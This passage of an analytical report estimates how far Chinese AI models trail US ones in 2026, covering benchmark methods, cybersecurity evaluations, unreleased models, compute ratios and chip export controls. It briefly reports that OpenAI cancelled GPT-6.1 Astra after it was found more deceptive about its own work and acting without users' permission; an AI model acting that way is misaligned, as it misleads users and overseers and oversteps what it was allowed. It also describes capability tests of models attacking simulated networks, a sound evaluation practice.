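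The weighting is easier to criticise, because half of it falls on the three benchmarks where DeepSeek did worst. Abstract reasoning and cybersecurity have one benchmark each, so ARC-AGI-2 and the hacking tasks each count for a fifth of the comparison. PortBench, one of two software tests, counts for a tenth. An analyst who gave less weight to cybersecurity and abstract reasoning would find a shorter lag. By Epoch AI's scores, Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4, was at least five months behind, so the two methods may not give very different estimates.

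In July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3 on cybersecurity only. They did not state a lag in months, but the gap was large. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code on the target. The strongest US models achieved it on 20 vulnerabilities on average.

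The institutes also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step job that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest US models in earlier tests had succeeded in six and seven. The network had no defenders, so real attacks would be harder.

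These results are preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone. The testers switched off the US models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what the models can do rather than what a customer can get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so someone who wants to break into a network might get more help from it than from a stronger US model that refuses.

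### Why some measures show near parity

Several widely quoted figures suggest that China has almost caught up. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cites two of them. Stanford University's AI Index found that the best US model led by 2.7 percent in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed". Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at around 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. It had been 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the year before.

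The AI Index also reported that US and Chinese models had traded places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025. On the ECI, every frontier model from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Both can be true because the rankings measure different things.

Earlier editions of the AI Index took their comparison of the two countries from Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. If the 2.7 percent also comes from Arena, it is a gap of about 40 points between two chess-style ratings of about 1,500. That would mean users preferred the US model in about 56 of every 100 comparisons. The percentage itself has no meaning because the rating scale's zero point is arbitrary.

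The percentage gap between two Arena ratings depends on where the rating scale starts. In the web page design scores that Counterpoint Research (2026) lists, Kimi K3 leads Claude Fable 5 by 48 points, so users should prefer its pages about 57 times in 100. That lead is 2.9 percent, but it would be only 1.8 percent if Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, which wouldn't change how often users prefer Kimi K3.

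User votes also tend to reflect style, layout and tone rather than the capabilities at issue in the pause debate, because most people ask questions that both models can answer. A model that can prove a hard theorem or break into a network gains little from that ability if few voters ask for either.

Bloomberg Intelligence's report mentioned LiveBench, a ranking based on test scores, in which Chinese models took two places in June. Test scores can't exceed 100 percent, so the gap between two models' scores shrinks as both approach 100 percent. Under the ECI formula, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.15, a US model with a capability of 160 should score 95 percent and a Chinese model at 152 should score 86 percent, a gap of nine percentage points. If both then improve by ten ECI points, they should score 99 and 96 percent, a gap of three percentage points, although the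 US lead is still 8 ECI points, or about seven months.

The fall from 9 to 3 percent between May and October may partly be an effect of bounded scores, because the percentage gap on a bounded test can shrink even when the follower isn't gaining. Bounded scores can't explain all of it, since Kimi K3 shortened the lag on the ECI by two to three months in a single day in July.

Among the broad indices, Kimi K3 did best on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which gives heavy weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. It placed third in July, with a lag of only one to three months. Developers can train models intensively on such tasks because a computer can check the answers. scaling01 found that Chinese companies had been improving faster than US ones on this index since about autumn 2025, and suggested as reasons this kind of targeted training, distillation, and the advantage of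 following a path that others have found. Extending the trend lines, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake US ones on the index in late 2027.

By December, all Chinese models had dropped out of the index's top ten, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. The best of them, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, which was 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2. In January the best Chinese model had been 4 points behind the leader.

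Part of this reversal comes from a new version of the index. Artificial Analysis raised the weight of non-public questions to 60 percent and that of complex agent tasks to 55 percent, and the new tests exposed weaknesses of Chinese models in scientific research and software engineering. But the gap also widened from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best US score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese one by 1. Those 6 points come from new models, so changes to the test explain at most the other 8 points of the widening.

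Huxiu also found that Chinese models had lost most of their price advantage on this index. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08. However, China Daily reported in October that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Popularity there depends on price and speed as much as on capability, so it doesn't show how close DeepSeek is to the frontier.

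| Measure | Date | Gap | Main reason it differs from the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7% | Probably user votes, on a scale with no true zero |
| DeepSeek's own tests of V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 2 months | Public tests chosen by the developer |
| CAISI's tests of V4 Pro | April 2026 | about 8 months | Held-out tests, heavy weight on hacking and puzzles |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% | Probably bounded test scores |
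| Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 to 3 months | Weight on agent tasks and short coding problems |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | about 3% | Probably bounded test scores |
| Intelligence Index, MiniMax-M4 | December 2026 | 18 points | More non-public questions, new US models |

The measures that show near parity are useful to a company choosing a model for everyday work. The objection to a pause concerns the most advanced capabilities, which difficult, non-public tests measure better. On those tests, the lag in 2026 was about four to eight months.

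### The position in early December 2026

The latest Chinese model with a reported ECI score is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released on 23 October and which scored 162. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April. If one of them was the first US model to reach 162, the lag was six months when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

That date is uncertain because in May Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 at 158.2 and GPT-5.5 Pro at 159.4, both below 162. Epoch AI's later recalculations raised the scores of recent models, and Claude Fable 5 went from about 160 in July to 162.5 in September. The same increase would bring GPT-5.5 Pro to just under 162, close enough to count as a tie. If GPT-5.5 Pro did fall short, the first widely available US model at that level would be Fable 5, released on 9 June, and the lag would be four and a half months.

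By 5 December the lag had grown by another six weeks, to about 6–7.5 months, if no newer Chinese model has beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro. MiniMax-M4 may have, since it scores highest of the Chinese models on the Intelligence Index. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, probably has not, since it scores lower than MiniMax-M4 on that index.

The forward-looking gap is longer. According to Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when Anthropic released it two days earlier. It was 12 points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. At 14 points a year, Chinese developers would need about ten months to cover that distance:

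12 points ÷ 14 points a year = 0.86 years ≈ 10 months

The ten months began on 23 October, when Moonshot reached 162, so they end around the beginning of September 2027. That is about nine months from early December.

The forward gap exceeds the backward one because US developers have recently improved much faster than their long-run average. If they reached 162 on 23 April and 174 on 9 November, they gained 12 points in 200 days, a rate of 22 points a year. Chinese developers would have to match that rate to gain the same 12 points in six and a half months.

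However, 14 points a year is the US trend since 2024, and it is uncertain whether Chinese developers can match it. The Chinese trend lines that scaling01 fitted in July give a wide range of other rates.

| Assumed Chinese pace (ECI points a year) | Source of the pace | Months from 162 to 174 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | Chinese frontier, July 2026 fit | 17 |
| 13.8 | Moonshot's own trend | 10 |
| 14 | US frontier since September 2024 | 10 |
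| 16.2 | Z.ai's own trend | 9 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a first test of these lines. If 2.5 points of its score come from recalculation, as with Fable 5, it would have scored about 159.5 on the July scale. The line for the whole Chinese frontier reaches that level at the start of January 2027, more than two months after the model's release. Moonshot's own line reaches it in mid-November, three weeks after the release. One model is weak evidence, but it favours the ten-month estimate over the seventeen-month one, at least while Moonshot keeps the computing power it had in 2026.

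All of these results are uncertain by several months. In September, the 90 percent interval for Kimi K3's score was about five points wide, which is more than four months of progress at 14 points a year. The interval for Kimi K3.1 Pro is unlikely to be much narrower.

### Estimates by observers and developers

Outside observers mostly put the lag somewhat above the release-day figures. Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology and industry, wrote in *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, Hoover Institution, November 2026) that US laboratories lead "by six to nine months". Wang attributed the lead to US companies' far greater computing power and their higher revenue, which they use to attract researchers, including many from China. Wang urges Americans to overcome their fears of AI so that they can pull further ahead, and so has no motive to overstate the lead. The range is also consistent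 with the ECI reading for early December.

At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind US models. Ahmed blamed export controls, chip technology that is still maturing and a crackdown on distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described the same pressure from the US government and American competitors.

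The most specific evidence for a growing lag is a delay at Z.ai. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites anonymous people familiar with the matter, who said the company had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. It missed that date partly because US companies' safeguards against distillation have become more effective. A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced US chips in overseas data centres, and one of the sources said it could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing, smaller model.

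Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If Moonshot were the only Chinese company setting records and each new model were still five months behind on release, a one-year gap between releases would raise the average lag from eight months to eleven. The companies have an interest in publicising such difficulties if they hope to get the rule relaxed, but outsiders can check that Z.ai missed its release date.

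Chinese developers' statements about their own models imply a much shorter lag. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, it said the model performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026), but Fable 5 beat it on most of Moonshot's own benchmarks. DeepSeek's results for V4 Pro implied a lag of two months. Developers choose which tests to publish, and both companies' models did worse on tests that outsiders chose.

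Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, told China Daily that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it, or about one generation of models. Epoch AI's series shows a less dramatic catch-up, in which the lag never exceeded 14 months after the start of 2023 and never fell below four months in the data to the end of 2025.

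Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, was more cautious. Yu thinks Chinese models are broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic capabilities and sometimes better in Chinese, but weaker at difficult reasoning and tool use. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who co-founded Z.ai, said China still has to catch up in high-end chips and in the fundamental design of AI systems. Their assessments fit better with CAISI's results, in which DeepSeek's model nearly matched GPT-5.5 on familiar questions but fell far behind on unfamiliar ones.

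## Unreleased models and the true position of the frontier

A halt to training would start from the best models companies have, including unreleased ones. In 2026, US developers often had a strong new model for a month or more before the public could use it. If Chinese developers release their models sooner after finishing them, release dates make the US lead look shorter than it is.

The size of the error depends on the delay in both countries. If a delay is the time from a model's first internal use to its release, then:

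internal lag = public lag + US delay − Chinese delay

If the public lag is six months, and US labs delay releasing their models by two months and Chinese labs by one, the internal lag is seven months. If the two delays are equal, the internal lag equals the public lag, however long the delays are.

### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a large body of text, then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Employees may start using an early version during this second stage. The company runs its own safety tests, usually gives outside testers access, and may show the model to the government. It sometimes gives a few customers early access. These steps overlap, so adding up their lengths would overstate the delay before release.

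Outside testing accounts for only part of the delay. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to collect the published testing periods and spot-checked the results. OpenAI began recruiting testers for GPT-4 about seven months before its release. Measured from the start of that recruitment, the record 14-month Chinese lag behind GPT-4 would have been about 21 months. Testing periods have since become much shorter. The evaluation group METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release, and the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. miclchen lists no testing periods for Chinese developers.

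Government review is a newer step before release in the US. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a framework under which companies can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to their models before a broader release (Fortune, 2026). The Center for American Progress notes that the framework exempts Chinese open-weight models.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's trained parameters by 27 July, 11 days after announcing the model, a step that closed models don't have. Measuring the Chinese lag to the parameters' release instead of the announcement would lengthen it by up to 11 days.

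### How many weeks each case adds

The best-documented delay between internal use and public release is that of Claude Mythos Preview. Early signs in training worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour safety review before letting employees use a model widely. Employees got access on 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave access to only a few partners, for defensive cybersecurity. The public got a comparable model on 9 June, 15 weeks after the first internal use of Mythos Preview. This was Claude Fable 5, a new model that Anthropic described as modestly better than Mythos Preview on tests of autonomous work.

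Both figures may be too high, because the February model was an early version and, as scaling01 pointed out, may not have been the one Anthropic tested for its April report.

Counting Mythos Preview could lengthen the current Chinese lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162 on the ECI in October, a level that US developers first reached publicly on either 23 April or 9 June. In July, scaling01 had put Mythos Preview at 161. If recalculation raised that score as much as it raised Fable 5's, Mythos Preview would now be at about 163.5. Anthropic would then have had a model at Kimi K3.1 Pro's level on 24 February, almost eight months before Moonshot released its own. The lag would be eight weeks longer than if counted from 23 April and 15 weeks longer than if counted from 9 June.

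The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do not add to a lag measured from release dates, because Fable 5 was already out when the order arrived on 12 June. The order required a licence to supply either model to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to The Free Press Journal. Dating Fable 5 from its return after the 19-day suspension would put the US frontier three weeks too late.

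Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, the first time it had made such a request before a release. About 20 companies got the model on 26 June and everyone else got it on 9 July, so the restriction added 13 days. But OpenAI had already been showing the model to officials for a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), so the whole delay was at least six weeks.

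OpenAI had its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, for at least four weeks before releasing it. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities, and it slowed the release to do more testing (first reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). It later concluded that Astra did have such abilities, and released it on 3 September with stronger safeguards.

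OpenAI had planned to launch the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but cancelled the release on 28 September. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported for The Wall Street Journal that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but that it was also more deceptive about what it had done and went ahead without asking users for permission. A cancelled model's capability level appears in the public record only when another model reaches it. If Claude Fable 5.2 was the first to do so, on 9 November, the cancellation hid that level for at least six weeks.

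On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Sol by 23 November, according to MacRumors (2026). If the mathematics model was an early version of GPT-6.2, the public waited up to seven weeks after the manuscripts appeared. If OpenAI still had not released it by 5 December, the wait had reached almost nine weeks. Neither figure includes the time the model spent on the mathematics. The manuscripts are evidence of strength in only one field, so they don't establish how capable the model is in general.

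| Case | Period counted | Weeks added to a lag read from release dates |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, to its announcement | 24 February to 7 April | 6 |
| Mythos Preview, to general release of Fable 5 | 24 February to 9 June | 15 |
| Export controls on Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July | 0 |
| GPT-5.6, restricted launch only | 26 June to 9 July | 2 |
| GPT-5.6, from first showing to officials | late May to 9 July | at least 6 |
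| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August to 3 September | at least 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (cancelled) | 28 September to 9 November | at least 6, if Fable 5.2 was the first to match it |
| October mathematics model | 6 October to November or later | up to 7 if it became GPT-6.2, almost 9 if still unreleased |

Apart from Mythos Preview, these models are probably too recent to affect the backward-looking lag yet. They will affect it once Chinese models reach the same level, but they already matter for the forward-looking gap.

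Anthropic also had a stronger model that it never meant to sell. Its risk report for the period to 15 July described an internal "Model 2" as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5" (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). The company told Axios that it trains many such exploratory versions (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Its next Fable model, 5.1, came out on 1 September, seven weeks after the end of the period the report covers. The training data for Fable 5.1 ran into June (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026), so Anthropic finished training it at most about 13 weeks before release.

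### Reasons for a smaller correction

Chinese developers must also have their models for some time before release. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it announced Kimi K3, so it had a working model to test before then. How long it had been using that model is unknown, and there is no public evidence on the usual delay at any Chinese laboratory. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) asked Z.ai and four other developers about internal use, including whether outside safety tests came before or after it, but the published questions do not cover how long a model stays inside the company. scaling01 guessed that more thorough US safety testing could add a month to the gap.

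The delay between when Chinese developers build a model and when they release it could also grow. According to the Center for American Progress, some experts read President Xi's summer speech as a sign that China might restrict its open-weight models if they raised security problems. Release dates would then become a less reliable guide to the models Chinese developers have.

Commercial plans also affect the timing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public while their release schedules might be diverging. Anthropic shortened the wait for Fable 5 by launching it with deliberately broad filters, which it acknowledged at launch sometimes blocked harmless requests. A company could also hold back a finished model until a rival pressures it to release. The formula is the same whatever the reason for a delay,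 but a delay that depends on business plans can change with every model.

Some unreleased models are also too unreliable to use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some employees a model trained for very long tasks, then suspended access because it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. A model that its developer can't trust adds little to a lead in research or defence, even if its test scores are high.

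Interruptions to training should not count as hidden lead, because they also delay a lab's unreleased models. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it stopped some higher-risk training exercises on unreleased models for several weeks in 2026. Parrack (2026) estimated in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release had set OpenAI back "weeks to months". Of these, only the cancelled release hid progress that OpenAI had made, because the failed runs and pauses delayed the progress itself.

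### A range for the correction

Most of the dated US cases suggest a delay of six to eight weeks before release, and the longest is 15 weeks. The delay for China has to be assumed. Three weeks would allow for testing and preparing a launch, but the delay could just as well be as long as the American one.

| Assumption | US delay (weeks) | Chinese delay (weeks) | Correction (weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
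| Equal delays | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Central guess | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Longest US delay, immediate Chinese release | 15 | 0 | 15 |

A reasonable correction to the public lag is therefore zero to three and a half months, with a best guess of one month. The correction could be negative if Chinese developers wait longer than US developers to release their models, though nothing published suggests they do. Adding one month to the public lag of 6–7.5 months in early December gives about 7–8.5 months. The upper limit is a little over nine months, the time since Anthropic's employees first had Mythos Preview.

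The correction to the forward-looking gap may be larger, because US developers have recently been improving faster than Chinese ones. At the US pace of 22 ECI points a year, seven weeks of unreleased progress amount to three points. Chinese developers gaining 14 points a year would need two and a half months to make the same progress. Subtracting three weeks for their own unreleased progress leaves a correction of almost two months. If both sides advance at 14 points a year, the correction is again one month.

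Developers could narrow the range by publishing the date each flagship model entered internal use, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. They would also have to publish a test score for the version in use on that date, since an early version may be weaker than the final one. The outside evaluators now working inside Anthropic could record both without revealing anything else about a model. The most valuable addition would be the internal-use date of a model from Moonshot, DeepSeek or another leading Chinese developer, because every estimate now relies on an assumed delay between internal use and release for Chinese models.

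### What each kind of pause would freeze

A ban on training would freeze the US frontier at the level of the best unreleased model. Companies could still release models they had already finished, so the public frontier might keep rising for weeks after training stopped.

The wording of the ban would determine whether US companies kept this hidden lead. If a new ban set its limit at the best public model, as the 2023 letter did, and covered use as well as training, companies would have to stop using any stronger model. A limit at the best existing model, released or not, would preserve the lead, but outsiders could check compliance only with access to the companies' internal models.

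Under a cap on research compute, the same delay would hide less progress. At half the recent US pace, seven weeks of progress would be one and a half ECI points instead of three.

A halt to chip purchases would not change what companies already have. It might later lengthen the delay before release, if a company had too few chips to offer a large new model to all its customers.

A ban on releasing models, but not on developing them, would make the US lead look smaller than it was. Suppose the United States is publicly 12 points ahead and stops releasing models for six months, while developers in both countries continue to improve by 14 points a year. Chinese models would gain seven points, and the public lead would fall to five. The real lead would not change, because unreleased US models would also have gained seven points. US companies could show this only by releasing their models or letting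 outsiders test them.

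## The US advantage in computing power under export controls

The United States is further ahead in compute than in models, and Parrack bases a case for pacing on this difference. Parrack estimates that US developers are only a few months ahead in research, but that the country has about nine times China's compute, which amounts to a lead of years. Other estimates since 2025 range from five to ten times, mostly because they count different things.

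### What more compute buys

A developer with more chips can train a larger model, or train one of the same size sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A larger number of weaker chips can make up part of such a difference. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C. The larger cluster would use more energy, and its engineers would find it harder to spread the work across the chips.

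Heim noted that even US companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. Some of the rest goes to experiments, and a company with more chips can test more ideas at once. Running more experiments only partly substitutes for having more time, so Parrack expects a leading US laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival to do research about 1.9 times as fast.

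After training, compute limits how many copies of a model can work at the same time. Heim compared these copies to remote employees. A country with ten times the compute can employ ten times as many, even if its models are no better. Parrack calculated that the US advantage in running models could be larger than its advantage in total compute. Suppose China has one unit of compute, the United States has nine, and China uses half a unit for research. If one US company matches that, the United States has 8.5 units left for running models and China has half a unit, a ratio of 17 to one. If three US companies each match it, which is closer to how the industry works, the ratio is 15 to one.

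The number of copies matters most for work that a country can divide among many agents, such as checking software for known kinds of flaws. It matters less if one side's model can do something the other side's can't do at all. Nine times as many copies of a US model may never find a vulnerability that a better Chinese model finds in an hour. A lead in compute therefore only partly makes up for losing a lead in models.

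### Published ratios and what they count

| Source | Date | US compute ÷ Chinese compute | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | 5 | National shares of advanced AI chips (75% and 15%) |
| RAND | spring 2025 | 6.4, or "roughly 10" | National capacity for all uses (77% and 12%) |
| Astral Codex Ten | late 2025 | 10 | Total operations per second |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | 7 | Chips that reached each country since 2022 (72% and 10%) |
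| Parrack | October 2026 | 9 | National AI compute |
| Parrack | October 2026 | 3.5 | One leading US laboratory and a Chinese counterpart |
| Wang | November 2026 | 7 | National compute capacity |
| Rhodium Group | December 2026 | 6 | Chips in the US and all compute open to Chinese firms |

The text of Heim's article puts US computing capacity at roughly ten times China's, but the shares in its chart, 77 percent for the US and 12 percent for China, give a ratio of 6.4 to one. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated shares of 75 and 15 percent for 2024, or five to one. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gave a ratio of ten to one and said the advantage was growing. Dan Wang's essay for Freedom Frequency gives the lowest national ratio of autumn 2026, seven to one, and also says the gap is widening.

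Analysts can assign a chip to a country by its location, its owner or its user, and the three can give different answers. If a Singaporean company buys Nvidia servers, installs them in Malaysia and rents them to Alibaba, the chips are Malaysian by location, Singaporean by ownership and Chinese by use. Epoch AI's newest estimates of national shares count chips by location. Using customs records, it estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

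Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, compares the chips installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese firms can access, including what they rent abroad. It therefore counts foreign data centres for China but not for the United States, which helps explain why its ratio of six is lower than Epoch AI's.

The US advantage is largest when measured by who owns the computing power. According to Epoch AI, five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while Chinese customers owned just over 5 percent, a ratio of almost 14 to one. Epoch AI's count leaves out smuggled chips.

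Smuggling accounts for much of the difference between the ratio of 14 and the usual figures. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip with Nvidia's H100. The world had about 20 million of them, since Google's roughly 5 million were a quarter of the total. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. Including these raises China's share to between 8 and 10 percent and lowers the ratio to between seven and nine, the range that contains Wang's and Parrack's figures.

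China's measured share of computing power also depends on the unit. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts convert a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed in low-precision arithmetic by the H100's. This ignores memory and the connections between chips, which affect how much of the peak speed a developer can use. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data but measures China's share in gigawatts of power, and gets 11 percent. The share is higher in gigawatts than in H100-equivalents, probably because Chinese-made chips do less computing per watt.

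Chinese figures are also less complete than American ones. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese numbers in Epoch AI's data on computing clusters as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China's infrastructure is opaque. A US-to-China ratio of computing power calculated from known data centres may therefore be too high.

The US advantage is fairly similar whether an estimate covers the installed stock or a year's additions, because most of the stock is new. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, 70 percent of the installed compute is less than a year old. According to the AI Futures Project, Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as US companies in 2025 and paid around 60 percent more for the same compute. Those figures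 imply that US companies added 6.4 times as much compute that year, somewhat more than the fivefold difference in the 2024 stock.

National ratios can exaggerate the gap between competing companies. Parrack's ratio is nine for the countries but 3.5 for single laboratories, which implies that the Chinese laboratory's share of its country's compute is 2.6 times as large as the US laboratory's share. The company ratio also depends on which companies are compared. In the AI Futures Project's 2024 figures, OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent of world compute and DeepSeek barely 1 percent, a ratio of at least five.

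### The export rules and their gaps

The US government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Errors in the technical limits let Nvidia sell China slightly altered versions of its chips, the A800 and H800. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models. A new rule in October 2023 extended the restrictions to both chips. Nvidia then sold China the H20, which is better suited to running models than to training them, until the US government required licences for it in 2025.

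The export controls also had a gap in manufacturing. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC made about three million chip dies that Huawei had ordered through a proxy company. Heim estimated that the dies had roughly the computing power of a million H100s, while estimates of smuggled chips at the time were in the tens of thousands.

In December 2025 President Trump loosened the controls by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and a January 2026 rule put the decision into effect. Under the rule, officials consider licences case by case for chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips.

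Few of those chips have arrived, and Beijing seems to be the main reason. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November. Another 600,000 or so were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to a Reuters report cited in Crawford (2026), *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong provide almost a third as much compute as China had in total at the end of 2025. The Chinese government, which wants developers to buy domestic chips, could let the H200s in without a change in US policy.

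Smuggling is harder to measure, and the figures vary widely. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. Its evidence includes reporters' interviews, sale contracts and photographs of chips from the market inside China. Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate in *Should We Track AI Chips?* of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 alone. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, which is around a million chips if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

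Trade records support part of this. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out Nvidia chips, paid about $34,000 per chip. At that price, the $3.2 billion difference would have bought about 95,000 chips, so Malaysia can account for only a small part of the higher estimates.

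Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad legally if neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China. Megaspeed, for example, bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, installed servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and others. US officials suspect that some of the chips also went to China itself. An Nvidia audit failed to find about 50,000 of them, though Nvidia later said it had located substantially all, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

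On 15 November 2026 the US government released the rule that may delay Z.ai's next flagship model. It is aimed at rentals like Megaspeed's, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says suppliers need a licence for advanced chips in any data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. They also need one to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer is a qualifying US-headquartered company. The law firm gives 19 November as the date the rule takes effect, but Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that it takes effect after 90 days, which would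 be in mid-February.

Officials can still grant licences, so the effect depends on how they use the rule. Rhodium Group modelled two policies. If the administration lets Chinese firms rent chips through large US cloud companies, the ratio of US to Chinese compute peaks at seven in 2027 and then falls. If it enforces the limits on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, the ratio doubles from six to twelve in 2027. This doubling is plausible if almost half of Chinese compute comes through the routes that enforcement would close. Chips already in China would remain there, but they would soon be a small part of the stock China would have had without enforcement. By 2030 the ratio depends mainly on how many chips Chinese factories can make.

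### From a ratio to years

If compute grows by a factor g every year, a country with a ratio R over its rival is ahead by:

lead in years = ln R / ln g

The formula gives the time compute takes to grow by a factor of R at that rate. If compute triples every year, a nine-to-one advantage equals a two-year lead, because two triplings multiply compute by nine.

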